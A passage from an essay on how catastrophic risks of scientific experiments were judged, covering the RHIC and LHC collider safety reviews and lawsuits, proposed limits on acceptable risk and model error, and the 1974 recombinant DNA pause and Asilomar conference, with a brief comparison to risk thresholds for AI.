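After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions. They wrote in the revised review that they "do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit" on the probability of disaster, but they still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. Kent objects that they had originally made and publicised a different case. This is a little unfair to the 1999 report, which did say that theory alone could exclude the danger. But the report also presented the cosmic-ray evidence as "ample reassurance",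 and public statements about RHIC relied heavily on that evidence.

Kent understood that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original report. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought renewed authorisation after the report was revised or drew the media's attention to the revision. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original. RHIC had been running since 2000. It went ahead after a review, despite a qualified physicist's objection that the risk had been badly assessed. Kent did not claim that a disaster was likely.

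### New arguments for the Large Hadron Collider

The committee's argument that black holes would not form did not apply to the next collider, the LHC. In 1999 the committee had called colliders powerful enough for quantum effects of gravity to matter "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. But in some theories space has extra dimensions, which could make gravity far stronger at very short distances. If one of those theories were right, the LHC might produce black holes. In 2003 a group commissioned by CERN concluded that these black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Physicists widely expect black holes to emit this radiation, but no one had observed it, and a few theorists had questioned whether it always occurs.

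CERN then commissioned another review. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), John Ellis, Gian Giudice and three colleagues calculated that cosmic rays had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. They acknowledged that speed was again a problem, because a black hole from a cosmic-ray collision would be moving very fast, while one from the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. Most such black holes should carry an electric charge, which would slow them down inside the Earth however fast they started. But neutral ones could pass straight through, so the Earth's survival would not be evidence that they were safe.

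Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, set out to close that gap. They supposed that black holes could be both stable and neutral, although they thought this contradicted basic quantum principles. In the theories that allow the LHC to make black holes, gravity is unusually strong below a certain distance and normal above it, and a black hole's growth depends on that distance. Giddings and Mangano considered two overlapping ranges:

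- If the distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to do noticeable damage before the Sun dies.
- If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, dead stars dense enough to stop even fast, neutral black holes. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are more than a billion years old.

Every possible distance falls into at least one range. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, which made their test harder to pass. They found similar limits from neutron stars, which are even denser. This was much better evidence than relying on Hawking radiation alone, because it held even if Hawking radiation did not exist.

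The LHC reviewers could use results from RHIC to assess the risk from strangelets. Dar and colleagues had warned in 1999 that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for the LHC's collisions between lead nuclei, and had advised finding better arguments. By 2008, measurements at RHIC fitted a model in which collisions behave like a very hot furnace, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making a strangelet to that of producing "an icecube in a furnace". RHIC's collisions of copper nuclei also supported the use of iron as a substitute for gold. The LHC's safety case was therefore stronger partly because RHIC had already run. Ellis and colleagues promised to check the furnace model with the LHC's first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions, which they could do only after the machine had started.

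*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) finds the history of the black-hole arguments troubling, because physicists kept the same conclusion but adopted a new argument each time an old one weakened. That pattern could mean that they had decided the answer beforehand, or that the answer was right and the evidence for it was improving. Giddings and Mangano's paper favours the second explanation, since they directly tested the weak point in the earlier arguments. The changes are still a good reason to distrust a safety case that depends on a single theory.

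A few scientists still objected. Otto Rössler of the University of Tübingen warned that black holes from the LHC could swallow the Earth. *Der LHC ist sicher* (KET, 2008), a statement on behalf of German particle physicists, ruled this out. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), Plaga described a black hole that would emit harmful radiation as it absorbed matter, yet leave no trace in white dwarfs. He proposed operating colliders differently to reduce any remaining risk. Giddings and Mangano replied in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), though *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* notes that they did not answer all of his arguments.

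Like RHIC, the LHC went ahead after review and despite dissent. It started in September 2008, broke down nine days later and stayed idle for 14 months, according to The Local. The cause was a technical fault, not concern about the risk. Neither laboratory's review called for a safeguard, because the reviewers had concluded that there was no danger to guard against. For RHIC, Kent had suggested that physicists test their understanding with a limited set of experiments before running the machine in full.

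### Why the courts declined to intervene

Wagner and a Spanish journalist, Luis Sancho, sued in Hawaii in March 2008. Their case depended on an American law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of any "major Federal action". In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii held that it had no jurisdiction because the LHC was not such an action. The United States had paid $531 million, less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. Judge Helen Gillmor acknowledged that scientists disagreed and that their disagreement was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but said that it should be aired through the political process.

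The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010). It held that a "speculative fear of future harm" did not entitle Wagner to sue. An order against the US government could not have helped him either, because CERN ran the collider and he had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit. Zyga (2010) reported in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* that the LHC had reached half its full energy by the time of the ruling.

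European critics also failed to stop CERN's collider. According to Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward*, the European Court of Human Rights took three days in August 2008 to refuse an emergency order against it. CERN also has legal immunity in its member states, so a German woman living in Zurich sued the German government. She wanted it to press CERN to limit the collider's energy to levels that older machines had already reached.

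Her case produced the fullest judicial discussion of the problem. Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), accepted that the state's duty to protect life applies at lower probabilities when the possible harm is greater. If a scientific project might cause harm on an apocalyptic scale, the state of science must "practically" exclude that harm. But the court also held that a complainant must explain coherently how the harm would occur, and cannot simply say that no one has disproved a theory. Otherwise, it reasoned, large experiments in basic physics would be impossible. The government was responsible for weighing rival scientific views, and courts could only check that it had done so responsibly. The court found that the government had, and rejected the complaint as inadmissible.

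None of these courts heard experts on both sides of the physics and decided who was right. The American courts never reached the question. The German courts considered scientific opinion only to decide whether the government could reasonably rely on it. NBC News' *German court rules that collider won't destroy Earth* describes a later ruling, in which an administrative court in Münster rejected a claim in view of CERN's own safety reports from 2003 and 2008. The courts deferred to officials, who relied largely on reviews that CERN had commissioned.

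### Could anyone else have judged the risk?

Most of the reviewers stood to gain from the research. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports that all four members of the Brookhaven committee had grants from the Department of Energy, which funds the laboratory, and that Sandweiss had led an earlier search there that found no strangelets. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz all worked in CERN's theory division. So did four of the five members of the 2008 safety group, including Mangano, whose own paper contained the group's main argument about stable black holes. In 2010 Ellis told *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion".

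CERN could have given outside specialists with no stake in the machine a majority on its 2008 panel. The panel did need specialists, because few people outside the field could have calculated how a microscopic black hole would grow inside a white dwarf. Kent, the most effective critic, was a theoretical physicist too. He had financial support from CERN while he wrote his critique, so a connection with the laboratory did not guarantee a favourable verdict.

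The reply is also weaker for the reviewers' statements about risk, where Kent found their worst mistakes. A risk analyst could have seen, without knowing particle physics, that a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth is not a comfortable margin, and could have caught the error before Brookhaven published the report. Kent recommended that institutions agree on acceptable risk limits in advance, start the research well before an experiment is due, and involve experts with no stake in it. The 2008 review set no such limit and gave no probability of disaster, saying only that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

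## How small must a chance of catastrophe be, and can such a figure be trusted?

Neither collider laboratory judged its machine against an agreed limit on the chance of destroying the Earth. Kent tried to derive one from the rules for other dangers and arrived at about 10^-15 a year, or one in a million billion. It is hard to show that a machine meets a limit that low, because the chance of a mistake in any safety argument is likely to be far larger than the limit itself.

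### From radiation rules to a limit on catastrophe

With six billion people in the world, Dar and colleagues' ten-year limit of 2 × 10^-8 on the risk from RHIC allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven committee's limit of 10^-5 allows up to 60,000. Kent thinks politicians would never have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, even though a risk of 2 × 10^-8 sounds negligible to an individual, at roughly an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. He guesses that most people would tolerate fewer than about ten deaths. He argues that the risk can be called negligible only if expected deaths are shown to be well below one, which requires a probability well below one in six billion.

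He reached his stricter limit by way of British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required operators of disposal sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below one in a million a year. Accidents of this kind would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent takes five as his example. The policy therefore accepts at most

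10^-6 × 5 = 5 × 10^-6 expected deaths a year

Dividing by six billion gives a chance of about 8 × 10^-16 a year of killing everyone, which Kent rounds to 10^-15. Dar and colleagues' limit works out to 2 × 10^-9 a year, two million times Kent's rounded figure.

Giving future lives the same weight as present ones lowers the limit again, to 10^-22 a year, because Kent's crude figure of 10^17 future lives is roughly ten million times the present population. He notes that the Board's guidelines already protect future people at least as much as people alive now. The guidelines only partly support equal weighting, because a rule against poisoning future people does not settle whether it is a loss if they never exist.

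The figure of 10^-15 also depends on how one reads the radiation rule. Kent treats the rule as a limit on total expected deaths, but the Board expressed it as a limit on the risk to the people most exposed. Read literally, the rule would just about allow a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing everyone, because each person's yearly risk would be one in a million. That reading is hard to defend, since it makes killing six billion people no worse than killing five. But Kent's limit still comes partly from his view of how deaths add up, not from existing policy alone.

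### Would such limits forbid almost everything?

One objection to a limit on risk is that it ignores the benefits of taking the risk. Kent accepts this only in part, since his claim that RHIC was not worth 120 certain deaths already takes into account the physics it would produce. He thinks the objection is stronger at 10^-15, because the chance that a collider leads to a discovery that saves a great many lives may well be higher than that. A collider might also lead to a discovery that kills a great many people.

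Others told Kent that his limits were "impossibly Utopian" and would stop many human activities besides colliders. He replied that regulators already limit the risk of much smaller accidents to one in a million, and that it was too early to worry about other activities before anyone had identified specific ones that would have to stop. He thought that more research before RHIC started could have considerably reduced the upper limit on its risk. He accepted that stricter rules might delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

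Ord and colleagues answer a more extreme version of the objection, that a sufficiently strict rule might seem to forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. They reply that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed used a similar absurdity against the LHC's critics, telling the *New York Times* that there was a minuscule probability that the collider "might make dragons that might eat us up". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* points out that the critics had a specific mechanism in mind, drawn from theories that physicists took seriously, and were not relying on the tiny chance that quantum mechanics gives to almost any event. Requiring a plausible mechanism keeps a strict rule from forbidding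 most ordinary activities, but someone still has to judge which mechanisms are plausible.

People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven also discussed an "asteroid test", which compares artificial risks with natural ones. An asteroid ten kilometres across hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years and could well wipe out humanity. Under the test, an experiment is acceptable if its yearly risk of causing extinction is below about 10^-9. Dar and colleagues' limit for RHIC nearly passes, while the Brookhaven committee's limit of 10^-5 over ten years is a thousand times too high. Kent rejects the test because one danger does not justify adding another. Nearly everyone now alive will die within 120 years anyway, but an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out how few they were by comparison. He adds that we may be able to deflect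 asteroids.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose an experiment passes one of these tests because a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Under the formula that Ord and colleagues proposed for model error, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, gives an overall chance of

10^-9 × 0.999 + 10^-3 × 10^-3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^-6

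The report's own figure contributes only about a thousandth of the total. The rest depends on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument fails, which is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Keeping the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw and varying only that guess gives very different answers:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
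|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^-6 | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 × 10^-9 | 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 10^-9 | 8 |

The same calculation shows that it is almost impossible to prove with a single argument that a risk is below Kent's limit of 10^-15. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the overall risk can be that low only if the chance of catastrophe is below 10^-12 even when the argument is flawed, and anyone who already knew that would hardly need the argument.

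Arguments can fail at several levels. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, using a theory of heat that did not include radioactivity, which nobody had yet discovered. The designers of Castle Bravo had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

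To estimate how often this happens, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other fields:

- Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of the drug administrations that researchers have checked.
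- About 11 per cent of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

None of these rates is a good measure of how often a safety report reaches the wrong conclusion. Physicists checking whether a machine could destroy the Earth presumably take more care than the average author, and many errors don't affect the result. Kent's own paper, for example, misstated the Brookhaven committee's weakest limit by a factor of two. He corrected the mistake only in 2015, more than a decade after publication, but it didn't affect his argument. But safety arguments can have many steps. Ord and colleagues count around 30 in Dar and colleagues' calculation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one would be about 0.3 per cent, which is 150,000 times the limit on risk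 that the calculation produced.

They then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument. It may be less bold than they suggest, because discovering a flaw in a safety paper would not make disaster likely. Physicists would fall back on what they had reason to believe before reading the paper, and many already had strong theoretical grounds for thinking the machine safe. Those grounds could also be mistaken, but a disaster would require both them and the paper's argument to be wrong.

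When Ord presented this argument at a conference in Oxford in July 2008, Mangano objected: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Ord replied that it should apply only to experiments that threatened humanity's existence, since people can recover from other mistakes. He could not name another such experiment when asked. In a correction to the article, Ord put the overall chance that the LHC would cause a disaster at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, or between 650,000 and 6,500 expected deaths at the time. The collider's safe operation since then is almost no evidence of who was right, because a safe outcome was overwhelmingly likely on either view.

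Safety arguments can still be useful despite model error, especially when several independent ones are combined. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano's paper on black holes for combining several arguments. They also recommended having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. But it is difficult to make arguments independent. Kent notes that the cosmic-ray limits used for RHIC relied on theoretical assumptions, so an error in the theory could have undermined both of the committee's reasons for confidence.

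### What survival can and cannot prove

Many safety arguments rely on something having survived so far. Its survival is good evidence of safety if we would still be here to notice its destruction, but much weaker evidence if the catastrophe would have killed all the observers. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that even if such catastrophes were very common, anyone able to ask about them would be living on a planet that had escaped so far.

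*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model of a giant volcanic eruption. To put numbers on the idea, suppose intelligent life would normally evolve on 1,000 planets, but an eruption strikes 500 of them and prevents it on 450. Observers then appear on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, or 9 per cent, have had an eruption, although the true rate was 50 per cent. If the eruption always prevented intelligent life, no observers would find evidence of one on their own planet. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, conclude that people who rely on past frequencies systematically underestimate the likelihood of such catastrophes.

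Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the bias by looking at objects whose destruction we could have survived. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. But this does not help with vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would destroy us at the moment we saw it. For that case, they used the age of the Earth, which formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles were frequent, few regions of space would have lasted long enough to contain planets that formed so late, and most observers would find themselves on older ones. From estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven committee had suggested that nature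 triggers any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as colliders would, so the yearly risk from colliders would be at most

10^-9 × 10^-3 = 10^-12

Kent disagreed in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). An asteroid or a strangelet can destroy a planet only after the planet exists. If such disasters occur at a constant rate, a planet that formed early and one that formed late have the same chance of surviving long enough to produce observers, so the rate cannot be inferred from the date of the Earth's formation. This objection barely applies to vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet formed there, and Tegmark and Bostrom's revised argument uses the formation date only for that case.

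Kent's other criticisms are harder to answer. On the Brookhaven committee's most cautious assumptions, natural disasters would be only ten times as frequent as artificial ones, not a thousand times, which raises the upper bound on the risk to 10^-10. He also argued that even 10^-12 was not "reassuringly small", because it is a thousand times his own limit.

A long history can still be evidence about the risk of extinction. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) note that our species has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were above 1 in 14,000, our chance of lasting that long would be below one in a million. They then modelled the time a species needs before it can study its own past, to test for the bias that arises because only surviving species can do so. In their simplest model,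 this bias changed the limit by less than a factor of two, however slowly that ability tends to develop. When extinction is likely, the few species that become observers must do so quickly, so they should find that their history is short. The result fails if becoming an observer always takes about the same long time, but they consider this implausible. There is also no settled way to reason from one's own existence, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes rival principles.

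Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that their limit does not cover dangers our ancestors never faced. For new technologies, the record would be too short even without any bias. If the chance of extinction were 1 per cent every year, humanity would still have a 45 per cent chance of surviving 80 years, so our survival since 1945 does not show that the yearly risk has been small.

### Setting the limit before the experiment

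Kent had called for disinterested reviewers and for limits agreed in advance. People who set a limit after seeing a risk figure can choose the limit to fit the figure.

CERN did not adopt the proposal. It describes the members of its 2003 safety group as independent scientists, and its *Safety of the LHC* says that a committee of external scientists endorsed the 2008 report. But CERN set no limit on the risk, and its physicists avoided giving probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* recounts that CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero, not that it was very small. When a colleague remarked in 2008 that Ellis had wisely not used the word "probability", Ellis replied, "Absolutely." Their worry was reasonable, because the public easily mistakes an upper limit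 for an estimate, but nobody can compare a risk with an agreed limit unless its assessors give a number.

Space agencies have come closer to what Kent wanted, by giving engineers a number to design for before any sample arrives. In the late 1990s, experts proposed a limit on the chance that a mission bringing rocks back from Mars would release an unsterilised particle on Earth, in case it carried Martian life. The European Space Agency later asked an outside body to recommend how much assurance such a mission should provide, and the European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012) was the result. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) cites a European standard from 2019 that applies the limit to particles as small as a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre. The target for containment is a chance of release below one in a million. However, nobody knows how likely a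 release would be to cause harm. If the chance of release were one in a million, satisfying Kent's 10^-15 in the year of the landing would require the chance that an escaped particle would kill everyone to be below one in a billion.

The figures discussed for AI are far higher. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside a laboratory, a 10 per cent chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that, with figures this high, the worry about tiny probabilities blocking everything is irrelevant to AI. Model error also matters less, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed argument barely changes an estimate of 10 per cent. The harder problem is that such estimates often have no detailed argument behind them to check. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations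 akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, Tegmark has called on companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system.

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models includes part of what Kent proposed. As quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign it commit to specifying which risks they will accept and to deciding on that basis whether to proceed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies must set measurable criteria in advance and take account of evaluations by independent experts when the code requires them. But the companies write the criteria themselves, whereas Kent wanted generally agreed limits.

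Company policies had not reached even that standard by late 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The policies largely lacked independent oversight, and seven scored zero even on involving internal auditors.

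## What did the 1974 pause on genetic engineering achieve?

In 1974, biologists suspended two kinds of their own genetic experiments for about seven months, although they had no estimate of the risk and had not agreed on how much risk was acceptable. Most of the work then resumed under new safety rules. The pause probably did not prevent a disaster, because the organisms turned out to be far less dangerous than the biologists had feared. It is still a famous example of scientists restraining themselves, and people calling for a slowdown in AI were citing it in October 2026.

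### Joining genes from different species

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The method relies on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. One of them, EcoRI, leaves short loose ends that stick to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. A scientist can use it to open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that many bacteria carry, insert a gene from another species and put the ring back into a bacterium. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene each time it divides.

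The experiments usually used the bacterium *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Scientists worried that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer genes through the population, or make infections resistant to antibiotics.

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA from a bacterial virus. His group considered putting the hybrid into *E. coli*. One of his students, Janet Mertz, described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. After consulting colleagues, Berg postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn and never went back to it.

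In January 1973 Berg gathered about a hundred scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in humans. One such virus, SV40, had contaminated early polio vaccines, but the several million people who received them showed no obvious change in cancer rates. Francis Black of Yale argued that if five or ten people died, this "might be a small price" for the lives that cancer research could save. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, objected that the dead might have had no part in the research. Participants in the later dispute rarely gave even a rough figure for the harm.

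### Who stopped what, and for how long

Later in 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, made the technique much easier. They joined two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*, where it multiplied. When Boyer described the work at a conference that June, two researchers asked the chairs to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee.

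By then, other researchers were asking for the materials to do similar work. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some were planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled.

The committee therefore appealed to everyone. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

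- Type 1: making new plasmids that might give bacteria toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strains did not already have, or new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics.
- Type 2: joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself in a cell.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", the 1974 letter that called for the pause, asked scientists to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but not to stop. The rest of molecular biology was unaffected. The letter acknowledged that the concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay some worthwhile experiments.

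The suspension lasted from July 1974 until the end of February 1975. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", and Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, also concludes that everyone complied. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, whose own method was at issue. David Baltimore, another signatory, set aside some polio research, and Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama promised to stop Type 1 experiments he had already begun.

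But the letter provided for no inspections, so we know only that no breach came to light in open research. In a forum comment about a possible AI moratorium, Kumar says the pause did not stop gene splicing in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme.

### The bargain at Asilomar

About 150 scientists returned to Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Some wanted few restrictions, including Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now called for the pause to end without the detailed rules that one working group had proposed. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say.

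One dissenter changed the recommendations of the working group on animal viruses. The group had proposed letting most experiments proceed under existing rules for moderately risky tumour viruses. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), refused to sign. He wanted the work to wait until scientists had gene carriers (plasmids or viruses) that could not easily spread. The next day the group issued a unanimous report that supported using weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories.

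On the third evening, a panel of lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that government would expect a say. Berg later said the lawyers had "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers stayed up writing a statement, and on the final morning an overwhelming majority agreed that work should resume with safeguards. Four or five people voted against the full statement, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. The following day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

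The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. The pause ended for most of the field but continued for the work that seemed most dangerous, including any experiments using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. Cultures of more than ten litres were also deferred if the altered organisms might make something harmful.

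### Which safeguards were ready?

The NIH turned these proposals into fuller guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment had four levels:

- P1: standard laboratory practice.
- P2: a few extra precautions, such as avoiding sprays of fine droplets.
- P3: a laboratory kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air flows in and not out.
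- P4: airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving, as for the deadliest known germs.

Biological containment meant using bacteria that would probably die if they escaped. At the lowest level, EK1, researchers used K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that was already unlikely to colonise the gut. At EK2, they had to use a version altered so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the lab. EK3 required the same protection, confirmed by feeding tests on animals.

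One in 100 million sounds extremely safe, but a litre of dense *E. coli* culture contains roughly a trillion bacteria. If the whole litre escaped, the expected number of survivors would be

10^12 × 10^-8 = 10,000

Weakened bacteria therefore could not replace secure laboratories, especially for large cultures.

Some of these protections were only plans when the pause ended:

| Safeguard | State in February 1975 |
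|---|---|
| Basic laboratory hygiene | Microbiologists knew the methods, but many of the molecular biologists entering the field had little training in them |
| Secure laboratories | They existed, but the most secure ones were scarce |
| Weakened bacteria and carriers | Still in development; scientists had sketched one safer virus during the conference |
| Evidence about survival outside the laboratory | Very limited |
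| National rules | Interim US rules began the day after the conference; the guidelines followed in 1976 |

Berg and his co-organisers expected the weakened organisms to be available "in the near future" and believed they could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Researchers did produce them, but Grace reports that the altered *E. coli* was hardier than its makers believed.

The forecast that safeguards will be ready first did poorly here, since Cohen and Boyer had put new combinations of resistance genes into *E. coli* more than a year before any special rules existed. The safeguards-first assumption held up better as a promise to wait. The organisers did not let researchers combine most animal-virus DNA with bacterial carriers until they had organisms shown to have a limited ability to grow outside the laboratory. They applied the same condition to random fragments of DNA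 from mammals and birds, so these experiments were delayed for as long as the safeguard was missing.

### A second pause in Cambridge

The scientists had settled the rules largely among themselves, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, reopened the debate in 1976, when Harvard University wanted to build a secure laboratory for the research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, suggested that Harvard's scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster, and the city council called public hearings.

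Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month moratorium on experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment. The council later added three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 Vellucci asked for 90 more days and got 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. The three periods totaled about seven months, as long as the scientists' own pause.

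Meanwhile, a panel of residents reviewed the work. The city manager had rejected a proposal for a panel of supporters and opponents of the research and neutral citizens (Cambridge City Manager, 1976). The members included a physician, a clerk and a nun who worked as a nurse, and according to Cambridge Day, none had experience of biological research. They visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and watched Baltimore debate the biologist George Wald, who opposed the research.

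The panel concluded unanimously that the work could proceed under a version of the NIH guidelines. In 1977 the Cambridge City Council put the panel's recommendations into an ordinance, which required laboratories to write safety manuals and train their staff, and set up a city biohazards committee. Even Vellucci voted for it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The ordinance contradicts the National Library of Medicine's history, which states that none of the proposed federal, state or local controls became law.

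The residents' verdict is evidence that people outside a field can examine its risks without panicking or simply approving whatever its scientists want. They still depended on specialists for the facts, and their rules closely followed those scientists had written. But unlike the scientists at Asilomar, they had no experiments of their own that depended on the decision.

### Why the rules loosened

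By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. One would have created a national commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills, which lost momentum as no evidence of harm appeared.

In February 1978, Berg drafted an update to the 1974 letter but never published it, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). He wrote that more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH relaxed its rules by the end of that year, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By the end of 1981, most of the remaining restrictions were gone.

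The absence of accidents was only modest evidence of safety. Even if each study had carried a 1 per cent chance of visible harm, there would have been about an 8 per cent chance that 250 studies would cause none. Cancers can also take many years to appear, and researchers had done much of the work behind the barriers that the NIH was removing.

Evidence about how the feared harms would have to occur was more useful. Scientists at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. Biologists also learned that genes often move between species in nature, so the new combinations were less novel than they had seemed. Some of this evidence came from the research itself. The scientists at Asilomar had faced a dilemma, because some of the experiments they feared were also the most likely to show whether the fear was justified.

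### A model of responsible restraint?

Admirers point out that the scientists acted before anyone was hurt, accepted delays to their own work and changed the rules as they learned more. Berg and the geneticist George Church also credit Asilomar with improving laboratory safety generally, a benefit that did not depend on recombinant DNA being dangerous.

The scientists had controlled the agenda, however. Berg chose the final guest list, and the organisers limited the discussion to accidental biological hazards, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky, who complained that participants concentrated on experiments they wanted to do themselves and neglected commercial uses and misuse. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits,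 because that was "a social decision".

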